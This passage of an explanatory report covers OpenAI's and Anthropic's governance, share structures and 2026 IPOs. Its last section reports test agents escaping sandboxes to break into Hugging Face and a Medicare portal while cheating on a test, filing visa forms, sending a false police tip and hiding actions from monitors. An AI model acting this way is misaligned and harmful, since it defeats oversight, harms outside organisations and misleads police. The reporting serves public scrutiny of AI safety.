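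The attorneys general turned those powers into commitments that OpenAI cannot drop without risking legal action. The committee must remain part of the Foundation and keep its authority to halt a release even if it meets the company's thresholds. California also required a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On these matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

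The committee can therefore overrule the chief executive on a release. This power is easier to use than the power to dismiss him, which the board used in 2023, because holding back one model for a month costs money but does not force employees to choose between the chief executive and the board.

The committee's authority over other decisions about a model is less clear. Both attorneys general mention halting releases, but neither mentions halting a training run or use inside the company. The committee oversees safety in "model development and deployment", which could cover both. OpenAI set out the details in a September 2024 board document, which it had not published when Not For Private Gain asked for it a year later.

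Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and must receive any safety information its directors get. This helps with the problem Toner described, but only if the executives tell the company's directors the truth. Not For Private Gain also questions whether part-time directors can supervise thousands of employees without their own full-time staff and outside experts.

### What else the attorneys general required

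OpenAI made 20 commitments. The company must keep a majority of independent directors and report publicly on its mission at least once a year. Its senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The attorney general can hire experts to examine a major transaction at the Foundation's expense.

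The company also had to adopt the OpenAI Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with and start assisting any developer that shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, so it does not legally bind the company.

The attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI was a charity that wanted to change its form. Charity law would not have given them the same power over Meta or xAI. The attorneys general also relied heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures. California's agreement not to object is conditional on the accuracy of what the company told the state, and Bonta's office wrote that it was relying solely on that information and OpenAI's representations.

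### Two boards with nearly the same members

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had eight directors, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Altman, the chief executive, was one of those seven, so he helps govern the body that supervises him. Taylor chairs both boards.

OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance". But a director who serves on both boards must put the mission first at the Foundation, and at the company must balance it against profit on everything except safety and security. California requires yearly training on the difference. Ellen Aprill, the scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protection than the earlier proposals, but that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

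Not For Private Gain goes further, arguing that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, Class N shares would chiefly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid by Elon Musk. The shares can protect either OpenAI's mission or its management, depending on who sits on the Foundation's board.

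The company's board also decides for itself which of its directors count as independent. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that some of them have ties to OpenAI through other businesses.

In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, its second director who does not sit on the company's board. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. He also joined the safety committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

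Christiano is a new director with relevant expertise, as Not For Private Gain had requested. His appointment meets Delaware's condition that, within a year, two Foundation directors not sit on the company's board. California requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano's appointment would not meet California's condition.

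Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at CAISI, the US testing body. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal deals with the conflict of interest, but it leaves CAISI without one of its experts for model evaluations, its central task.

### Is the control real?

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, but this is weak evidence against his claim because the company presented the pause as its own choice.

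In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, published in Fortune, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) warn investors about nearly the opposite danger. They argue that buyers of OpenAI's shares may not realize that a charity controls the company, can sell its stake without losing control, and must put its mission above the share price. The charity also has authority over "safety and security decisions", which the company's articles don't define. Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations. The coalition asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, to pause a listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI discloses these risks.

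Both criticisms could be correct. A power that the Foundation has never visibly used may look worthless to the public and still worry an investor, who cannot know when a future board might use it. If the SEC made OpenAI explain how the committee works, investors and the public would both learn more about it.

OpenAI had answered earlier versions of the charity argument. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said it would continue to comply fully with the law and that many of its critics' legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". When the restructuring closed, OpenAI claimed in *Built to benefit everyone* that it had the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Neither document addresses what investors should know about Class N. Bracy and Aguilar also report that California's attorney general confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, and in November 2026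 the state sued the company.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". He wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men and unwind the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it had not promised to remain a nonprofit in return for his donations, and that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit company and tried to control it.

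On May 18, 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. California allows three years to bring claims about a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and the jury decided that he had known of the relevant conduct as early as 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it.

The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the finding was factual. Mondaq's Chinese-language analysis *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reported that by August the court had not issued the separate judgment he needed to appeal immediately. The rest of the case is about competition.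 Musk and xAI claim that OpenAI and Microsoft used exclusive deals and limits on investors to shut out rivals. OpenAI has countersued, and the judge has appointed a mediator.

The verdict removed the most serious private challenge to the restructuring. The two attorneys general are now the outsiders best placed to enforce the Foundation's duties, and they can still go to court if its directors neglect those duties.

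### A listing in 2027

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. At the same time, Altman published a post arguing against control of AI by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). The company had been preparing for a possible listing by the end of 2026, but in November Brockman said it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By early December it had set no date. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) put the listing in the first half of 2027.

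OpenAI sought $30 billion in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but cut this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion when investors showed less interest than it expected. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal target, largely because customers were unenthusiastic about its latest model, GPT-6.2, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

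NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) reports that Brockman wrote to employees on December 3 that OpenAI would be a public company and would face closer scrutiny of its business results. He added that most projects should aim to deliver within about six months. If the safety committee held back a major model during those months, it would do so while the company was trying to impress investors.

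A listing would not give new shareholders a vote in electing directors unless the Foundation agreed to give them one. They could still vote to remove directors, and any new shares OpenAI sold to the public would reduce the Foundation's percentage stake. If that stake fell from 26% to 20%, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take the votes of about five-sixths of the other shares, down from nine-tenths at closing.

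## Anthropic's stock market listing and founder control at other companies

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. It filed a prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the SEC on October 26, revised it in November and began trading on the Nasdaq later that month. Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) reported that investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. Trading opened at $111.50 a share, which valued the company at around $2 trillion.

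Those investors own part of Anthropic but have very little control over it. Seven of its founders can decide most shareholder votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, elects most of the board. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that buyers could not change the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote", according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

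### Five classes of shares

A share normally gives its owner both a part of the profits and a vote. Anthropic separated the two by creating five classes of common stock. Only one is for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The table is based on descriptions in NDTV Profit and in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

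| Class | Main holders | Votes | Part of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share; 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC (a single share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters | No |
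| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

General votes cover shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Founder LLC controls 50.1% of these votes and has seven members: chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (president and board chair), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and people often call him a co-founder, but Protos pointed out that he is not a member.

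The one Class F share carries 50.1% of general votes no matter how many Class A shares Anthropic issues or how much the founders' own stock is worth. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven founders planned to sell about $260 million of stock in the listing and keep more than $18 billion, at a price that valued the company at up to $1.41 trillion. Each would then own about 1.3% of Anthropic, and all seven together about 9%.

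### How four founders settle a vote

Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to cast the whole Class F share. For example, three founders and every outside investor might support a shareholder proposal that Anthropic publish more of its safety tests, while four founders, who own about 5% of the company, oppose it. Founder LLC would then cast its entire 50.1% against the proposal, which would fail however many Class A votes it received.

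Dario Amodei has no more votes in Founder LLC than any other member. He and his sister need the support of two of the other five members to win a vote, and four of his co-founders can outvote him. This is the main difference between Anthropic and a company whose chief executive personally holds most of the votes.

Public investors can decide the result if the founders are divided. When no majority of the continuing founders agrees, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Seven founders cannot tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains, but six can split three to three. If the founders tied and 70% of the Class A votes favored a proposal, 70% of the Class F votes would too, and it would pass.

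### Replacing a director, the chief executive or the owner

Anthropic's board had seven seats shortly before the listing. A writer on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, set out who had filled them:

- Common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei.
- Preferred shareholders, who had invested before the listing, elected Yasmin Razavi.
- The trust elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat was vacant.

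The trust can replace one of its own directors without anyone else's agreement. Founder LLC has the deciding vote on the other seats, so four founders can elect or reject a candidate. Public shareholders can't force out any director.

Replacing the chief executive takes a majority of the board. NDTV Profit explained that the trust has no direct power to dismiss Amodei, and Popular AI reported that the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy under the prospectus. If the trustees lost confidence in him, they would first have to persuade their four directors to vote for his removal. If those directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others, but this would give Amodei and his allies time to respond.

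The vacant seat made this harder in October. If the trust's three directors had voted to dismiss Amodei and the other three had opposed them, the vote would have been tied, and loops writes that the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. The trustees had the right to a board majority, but they would have had to fill their fourth seat to be sure of it.

The founders cannot dismiss Amodei as chief executive through a shareholder vote either. Four of them could vote him off the board, but he would keep that job until the directors chose someone else.

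Either the trust's directors or four founders could block a merger, because Delaware law normally requires approval from the board and then from the holders of a majority of the votes. A hostile bidder could buy every Class A share on the market and still lose a general vote. Anthropic told investors that the structure could hinder unwanted mergers and takeover bids, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

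These rights are formal, as were those of OpenAI's directors in 2023. A board that dismissed Amodei would face a group of founders who hold half the general votes and help run the company. If they threatened to leave and the staff followed, the trust would have the same problem OpenAI's board had.

### How the trustees are chosen and who can change the trust

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. It has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors without a vote by shareholders or the public. The other trustees can decline to renew a trustee's term, but the rules for removing one earlier would be in the trust agreement, which was not public when loops wrote in October.

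The trust's membership changed quickly in 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had joined. Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, followed in July, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs in October. UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* does not list Cuéllar among the trustees at that point. The trust still had one empty seat and four trustees: Bernanke, Stubbs, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

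The trustees could lose their powers. Lawyers who helped design the trust explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders can amend it. The required supermajority grows over time because a firm commitment matters more as Anthropic's technology becomes more powerful. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that judged Anthropic's governance model better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement.

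Anthropic's charter seems to offer more protection than this. Loops found nothing in the pre-listing version that let other shareholders override the trust, and converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required its consent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier reading of the charter, reached a similar conclusion. But the charter protects whoever holds the Class T share, and the trust agreement governs the holder, so stockholders who changed the agreement could weaken the trustees without changing the share itself.

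After the listing, the trust's power depends largely on whose votes count toward the supermajority. If the Class F share counts, nobody can reach a supermajority without four founders, and those founders would already have more than half of the votes they needed to change the trust themselves. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees vote through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. On that reading, the trust is a much weaker check on Amodei when his co-founders and the staff all agree with him than when either group disagrees.

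### After the founders leave

The Class F share disappears once most of the founders have gone, and the employees' Class E shares expire with it. Until then, fewer founders may hold the same power. For example, if two left, three of the remaining five could direct 50.1% of general votes.

When Class F ends, Class A shareholders will decide general votes, but they won't control the company because the trust will still elect most directors. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust would then run Anthropic, though he expects this to happen only long after the date by which the company thinks AI will have transformed the world.

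The board will also become harder to replace. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the directors will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. Shareholders will vote on only about a third of the seats each year. Companies once widely used this structure to fend off hostile takeovers, but most large US companies now elect every director annually, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders.

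Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. If the share passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But the directors decide what that purpose requires in practice, so the protection would depend a good deal on whom the new holder elected.

### Doubts about the trust's independence

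*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, pointed to the stockholders' ability to change the trust without the trustees' consent, and to a clause that lets the company and some large, long-term stockholders enforce the trust agreement. The agreement was not public, so outsiders could not tell how many stockholders it would take to overrule the trustees.

Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors and says they hold no equity in the company. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Anthropic wanted to shield them from any financial interest in its success. A trustee who agrees to delay a profitable model therefore loses no money. This arrangement is an advantage over OpenAI's, in which most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. But the trustees' lack of a financial motive does not answer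 the critics' main objection, that stockholders may be able to overrule them.

The trust's designers defended the stockholders' power as a safeguard against the trustees. They have a point, because the trustees choose their own successors and without an outside check could misuse their control of the board for years. But the safeguard is hard to assess without knowing how large a majority of stockholders it requires. Near-unanimity would protect against a rogue trust, while a lower threshold could let investors remove the trust as soon as it cost them money.

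Mowshowitz's objection is that the trust looks suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. None of the four trustees in October had made a career in AI safety research, although Stubbs has written about the difficulty of reproducing scientific results obtained with AI. The trust advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Bernanke can judge whether executives are managing a crisis well, but he would need specialists to tell him whether a model was safe to release. The trust can now request outside reviews, which may provide some of that expertise.

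Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors and oversee governance. KSL reported that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The board's safety and risk committee has no founders. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust had elected.

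### Who can outvote other chief executives

Founders also control some of Anthropic's largest rivals. The founders of Meta and of Alphabet, which owns Google, hold shares with ten votes each, while most investors' shares carry one vote or none. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* described the listing as concentrating power in Elon Musk's hands.

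| Company | Chief executive | Who can settle a general shareholder vote | Who can outvote the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Nobody |
| Alphabet | Sundar Pichai | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | Page and Brin |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Musk | Nobody |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Any four of seven founders | Four of his co-founders |

Meta's shareholders elect the whole board, so Zuckerberg's votes let him replace any director who opposes him. Pichai is in a weaker position because he is not a founder and needs the continued support of Page and Brin. Amodei answers to a board that neither he nor the other founders can fill on their own.

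Lichtenberg also compared Anthropic with the New York Times Company, whose controlling family elects most of the directors through a special class of shares. The family has a large influence without running the newspaper day to day, and the trust is supposed to have a similar role at Anthropic. However, the people who run Anthropic also have a special share.

The founders' control at Anthropic is more durable than Zuckerberg's in one respect. His extra votes are attached to particular shares, so he would lose his majority if he sold enough of them. Anthropic's founders could sell nearly all their stock and still direct 50.1% of general votes for as long as the Class F share existed. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times. The pledge gives them less reason to chase a higher share price, but they would also lose less money if they ran the company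 badly.

### For and against founder control

Anthropic warned share buyers that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for its public purpose. Supporters of founder control worry that shareholders with a majority of votes could press the company to release a model early or to give way in a dispute, such as its quarrel with the Pentagon over military use, and could replace leaders who refused. Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". All seven left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since, which is some evidence that they share a view of the risks.

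But a group that has worked together for so long may also share blind spots. If four founders misjudged a danger, investors could not correct them, and the trust could do so only through the board. The Straits Times cites Meta as a warning. For years the company resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. The activists might have lost those votes even without Zuckerberg's extra shares. But his control meant that Meta could ignore them no matter how many other investors they convinced.

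At Meta, some investors were the ones asking for more caution. This also complicates the argument for insulating founders from investors, which assumes that founders care more about safety than investors do. Extra votes protect a founder's judgment whether it is careful or reckless, and Anthropic's investors cannot take those votes back if the founders change their minds about safety.

Control over shareholder votes also does not remove the pressure to compete. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, saying that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks. But Mowshowitz found in the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone. He also reports that the company's main plan is to have AI improve its own successors, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Founders who believe this have a strong reason to keep going even if no investor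 can force them to.

Suppliers can exert pressure too. Google and Amazon hold shares without general votes, but both are owed large sums for cloud services. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon "regardless of actual usage", according to Wall Street Journal figures that Mowshowitz cites. If Anthropic stopped training for six months, it would still have to pay for the computing it had reserved.

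Anthropic could afford to pause a model for a while. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its own part of the share sale brought in roughly $79 billion before fees. The total is about three times its computing and lease commitments for the following 12 months, which Business Today put at more than $70 billion. Investors have already handed over this money, so they cannot threaten to withhold it. For now, the founders also have the votes to pause a model.

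## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and the decisions to pause training

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organizations' computers. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software and sometimes the internet. Nobody had told these agents to attack outsiders. Both companies then halted some of their work, though no government had ordered them to.

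Developers test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to limit what they can reach. When testing hacking ability, developers also switch off many of a model's usual safeguards to find out what it could do without them. If the isolation fails, the escaped model is less restrained than the one customers use. This happened at OpenAI in July, when agents left a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

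About three weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, while researching medical spending. It retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked outside systems, according to the New York Times investigation *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026).

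### How long the companies took to tell anyone

Each delay in the table runs from the first break-in or submission to the company's own notice. Where only the month is known, the table gives a range that allows for any day in that month.

| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told a government or the public | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 (government) | 84 |
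| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 21 (public) | 10 |
| Anthropic models at three organizations | From April | By July 30 | July 30 (public) | 91–120 |
| Google's Gemini | May | Unclear | September (public) | 93–152 |
| Anthropic's visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 8 (government) | 130–160 |
| Anthropic's false police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 (police) | 81 |

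The last two events were less serious than the others. A Claude model submitted one visa application on the State Department's website in May and 19 in August, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. The forms were incomplete and the department processed none of them. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 applications to August 2025, but MeriTalk (2026) places all 20 in 2026. PJ Media also reported that another Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, which a spam filter caught before detectives saw it.

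For much of each delay, the company did not know what its model had done. OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the Medicare breach and at least 29 more to report it. Anthropic found the police tip after 72 days and told the police nine days later. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would shorten only the time between discovery and reporting. To discover incidents sooner, developers would have to monitor their tests while they run.

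The Hugging Face attack has the shortest delay, but only partly because of OpenAI. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, published an account on July 16 and brought in the FBI. OpenAI had not yet realized that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it connected that activity to the attack the next day.

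These events are a small part of the total. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by October 23 OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. OpenAI's agents had also interacted in unintended ways with the websites of the SEC and the Census Bureau. Anthropic's October report covered incidents on federal, state and local government sites, but the company did not name the agencies, at their request, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. Voters may therefore never learn which agencies a model interfered with.

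### The notice to Australia

The Medicare breach took place early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, 83 days after the breach by the local calendar. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament.

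The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. in an inbox for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office, the country's AI Safety Institute and its national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready.

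Both sides were slow. OpenAI had known for at least four weeks before it wrote to the Australian government, which then took nine days to pass the news to the offices that would have to respond. A government that wants early warnings needs someone available at any hour to receive them and enough expertise to recognize a serious one.

On October 6, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). This suggests that the company had waited to inform others until it understood the breach better. Kwon promised OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately in future, and he supported mandatory reporting. The company was also extending its review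 to tests as far back as November 2025.

Altman declined to appear before the inquiry. It could question the man OpenAI sent instead and embarrass the company, and the Australian government can pass laws for its own market. But OpenAI decides in San Francisco how to test an unreleased model, and Australia learned of this one only after it had broken into a government website.

### The warnings OpenAI had before July

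Months before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to Frenkel and colleagues, who had seen the messages. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

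In late May, a team inside OpenAI noticed that agents had reached the open internet without permission. The company let the evaluation continue, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The agents caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, blocked some of their access and allowed hacking tests to resume. By July 8 agents were back on the internet, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

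OpenAI's explanation is that the people handling the July outage did not know what the other team had observed in May. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company also conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI's account is that information did not reach the people who needed it, while the employees in the New York Times report say executives heard a warning and put the release schedule first. Both accounts can be true, because the emails were about monitoring in general and the May sighting was a specific event. Better monitoring might also have brought that event to the attention of people who could stop the tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that before the attack, it did not monitor every training run and test in which models used tools.

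Employees told the Times that president Greg Brockman and security chief Dane Stuckey made many of the daily decisions on security, and that Altman was not closely involved. If so, the chief executive, who has the final say on releases under OpenAI's rules, knew relatively little about the risks of testing a model beforehand. The board could have demanded reports, but only if it knew what to ask for. Marcus, in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), called for OpenAI to replace its management and for the board to be liable if it did nothing, though he doubted that the directors would act.

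Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Times that this was "in some sense" a problem specific to OpenAI, which he accused of very bad security and sloppy training. OpenAI has the most known incidents, but it has also searched billions of runs for them, and a company that searches less will find fewer. Similar disclosures by three of its rivals suggest that better management at OpenAI would not solve the whole problem.

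### How OpenAI rated Astra "Critical"

While OpenAI was investigating the July attack, it was also testing Astra, a stronger model that had no part in it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

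OpenAI wrote these criteria and decides whether a model meets them. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also tried Astra on a browser and an operating system with strong defenses, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026).

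OpenAI also judged whether its safeguards were good enough. In tests with prompts designed to bypass its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack. About one in 12 requests still got past the model, though OpenAI has other filters around it. In another test modeled on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable and released Astra on September 3, at first limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

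A Critical rating is supposed to halt development until OpenAI has specified matching safeguards. By the time OpenAI made the rating official, it had already restarted its largest training run and judged the safeguards sufficient, so the rating did not stop any work. However, OpenAI had paused Astra work that fell short of its new security controls as soon as it suspected the model might be Critical, which was more cautious than waiting 25 days to be certain.

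The threshold also would not have prevented the July attack. It measures what a model can do, while the attack resulted from how models behaved and how poorly OpenAI had isolated them. The main model involved was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated "High", one level below Critical. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but it had not applied them to this test. OpenAI plans to revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

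### Stopping and restarting at OpenAI

OpenAI paused parts of its work in stages but never stopped development as a whole. After tracing the July attack, it paused runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet from its research computers, then reviewed them one by one. It also locked away the main model responsible. On August 18, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, during which smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued.

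OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, when it decided that the run met security requirements it had written in the preceding weeks. Altman explained the slowdown by saying OpenAI had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's announcements of August 7, August 18 and September 1 do not identify who made the decisions or mention the board's Safety and Security Committee.

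The slowdown cost OpenAI money and delayed its new models. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even $15 million is less than three hours of OpenAI's revenue at the rate it reached in November. The delay probably cost far more, but no one outside the company can say how much.

On September 20, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and internal use involving tools for its most capable models. This pause was broader than the one in August. It ended on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

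To decide whether it could restart, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. Some succeeded by using previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. It reported that the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, more than three weeks after it happened.

The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another organization that evaluates AI safety, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

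Reuters reported on September 28, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits. Under OpenAI's rules, Altman or someone he designated had the authority to decide on the release, and the safety committee could have halted it if they had approved it. By late November, OpenAI was selling another model, GPT-6.2.

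### Anthropic's pauses and the pledge it dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a pledge to pause development of a model if the company lacked adequate safeguards for it. Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24. That month, Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

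The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may simply let a less careful rival take the lead. The same argument could be made against almost any safety measure that takes time. The new condition also excuses Anthropic from pausing when its main rivals are close to it, as they usually are, and the company decides for itself what counts as a significant lead.

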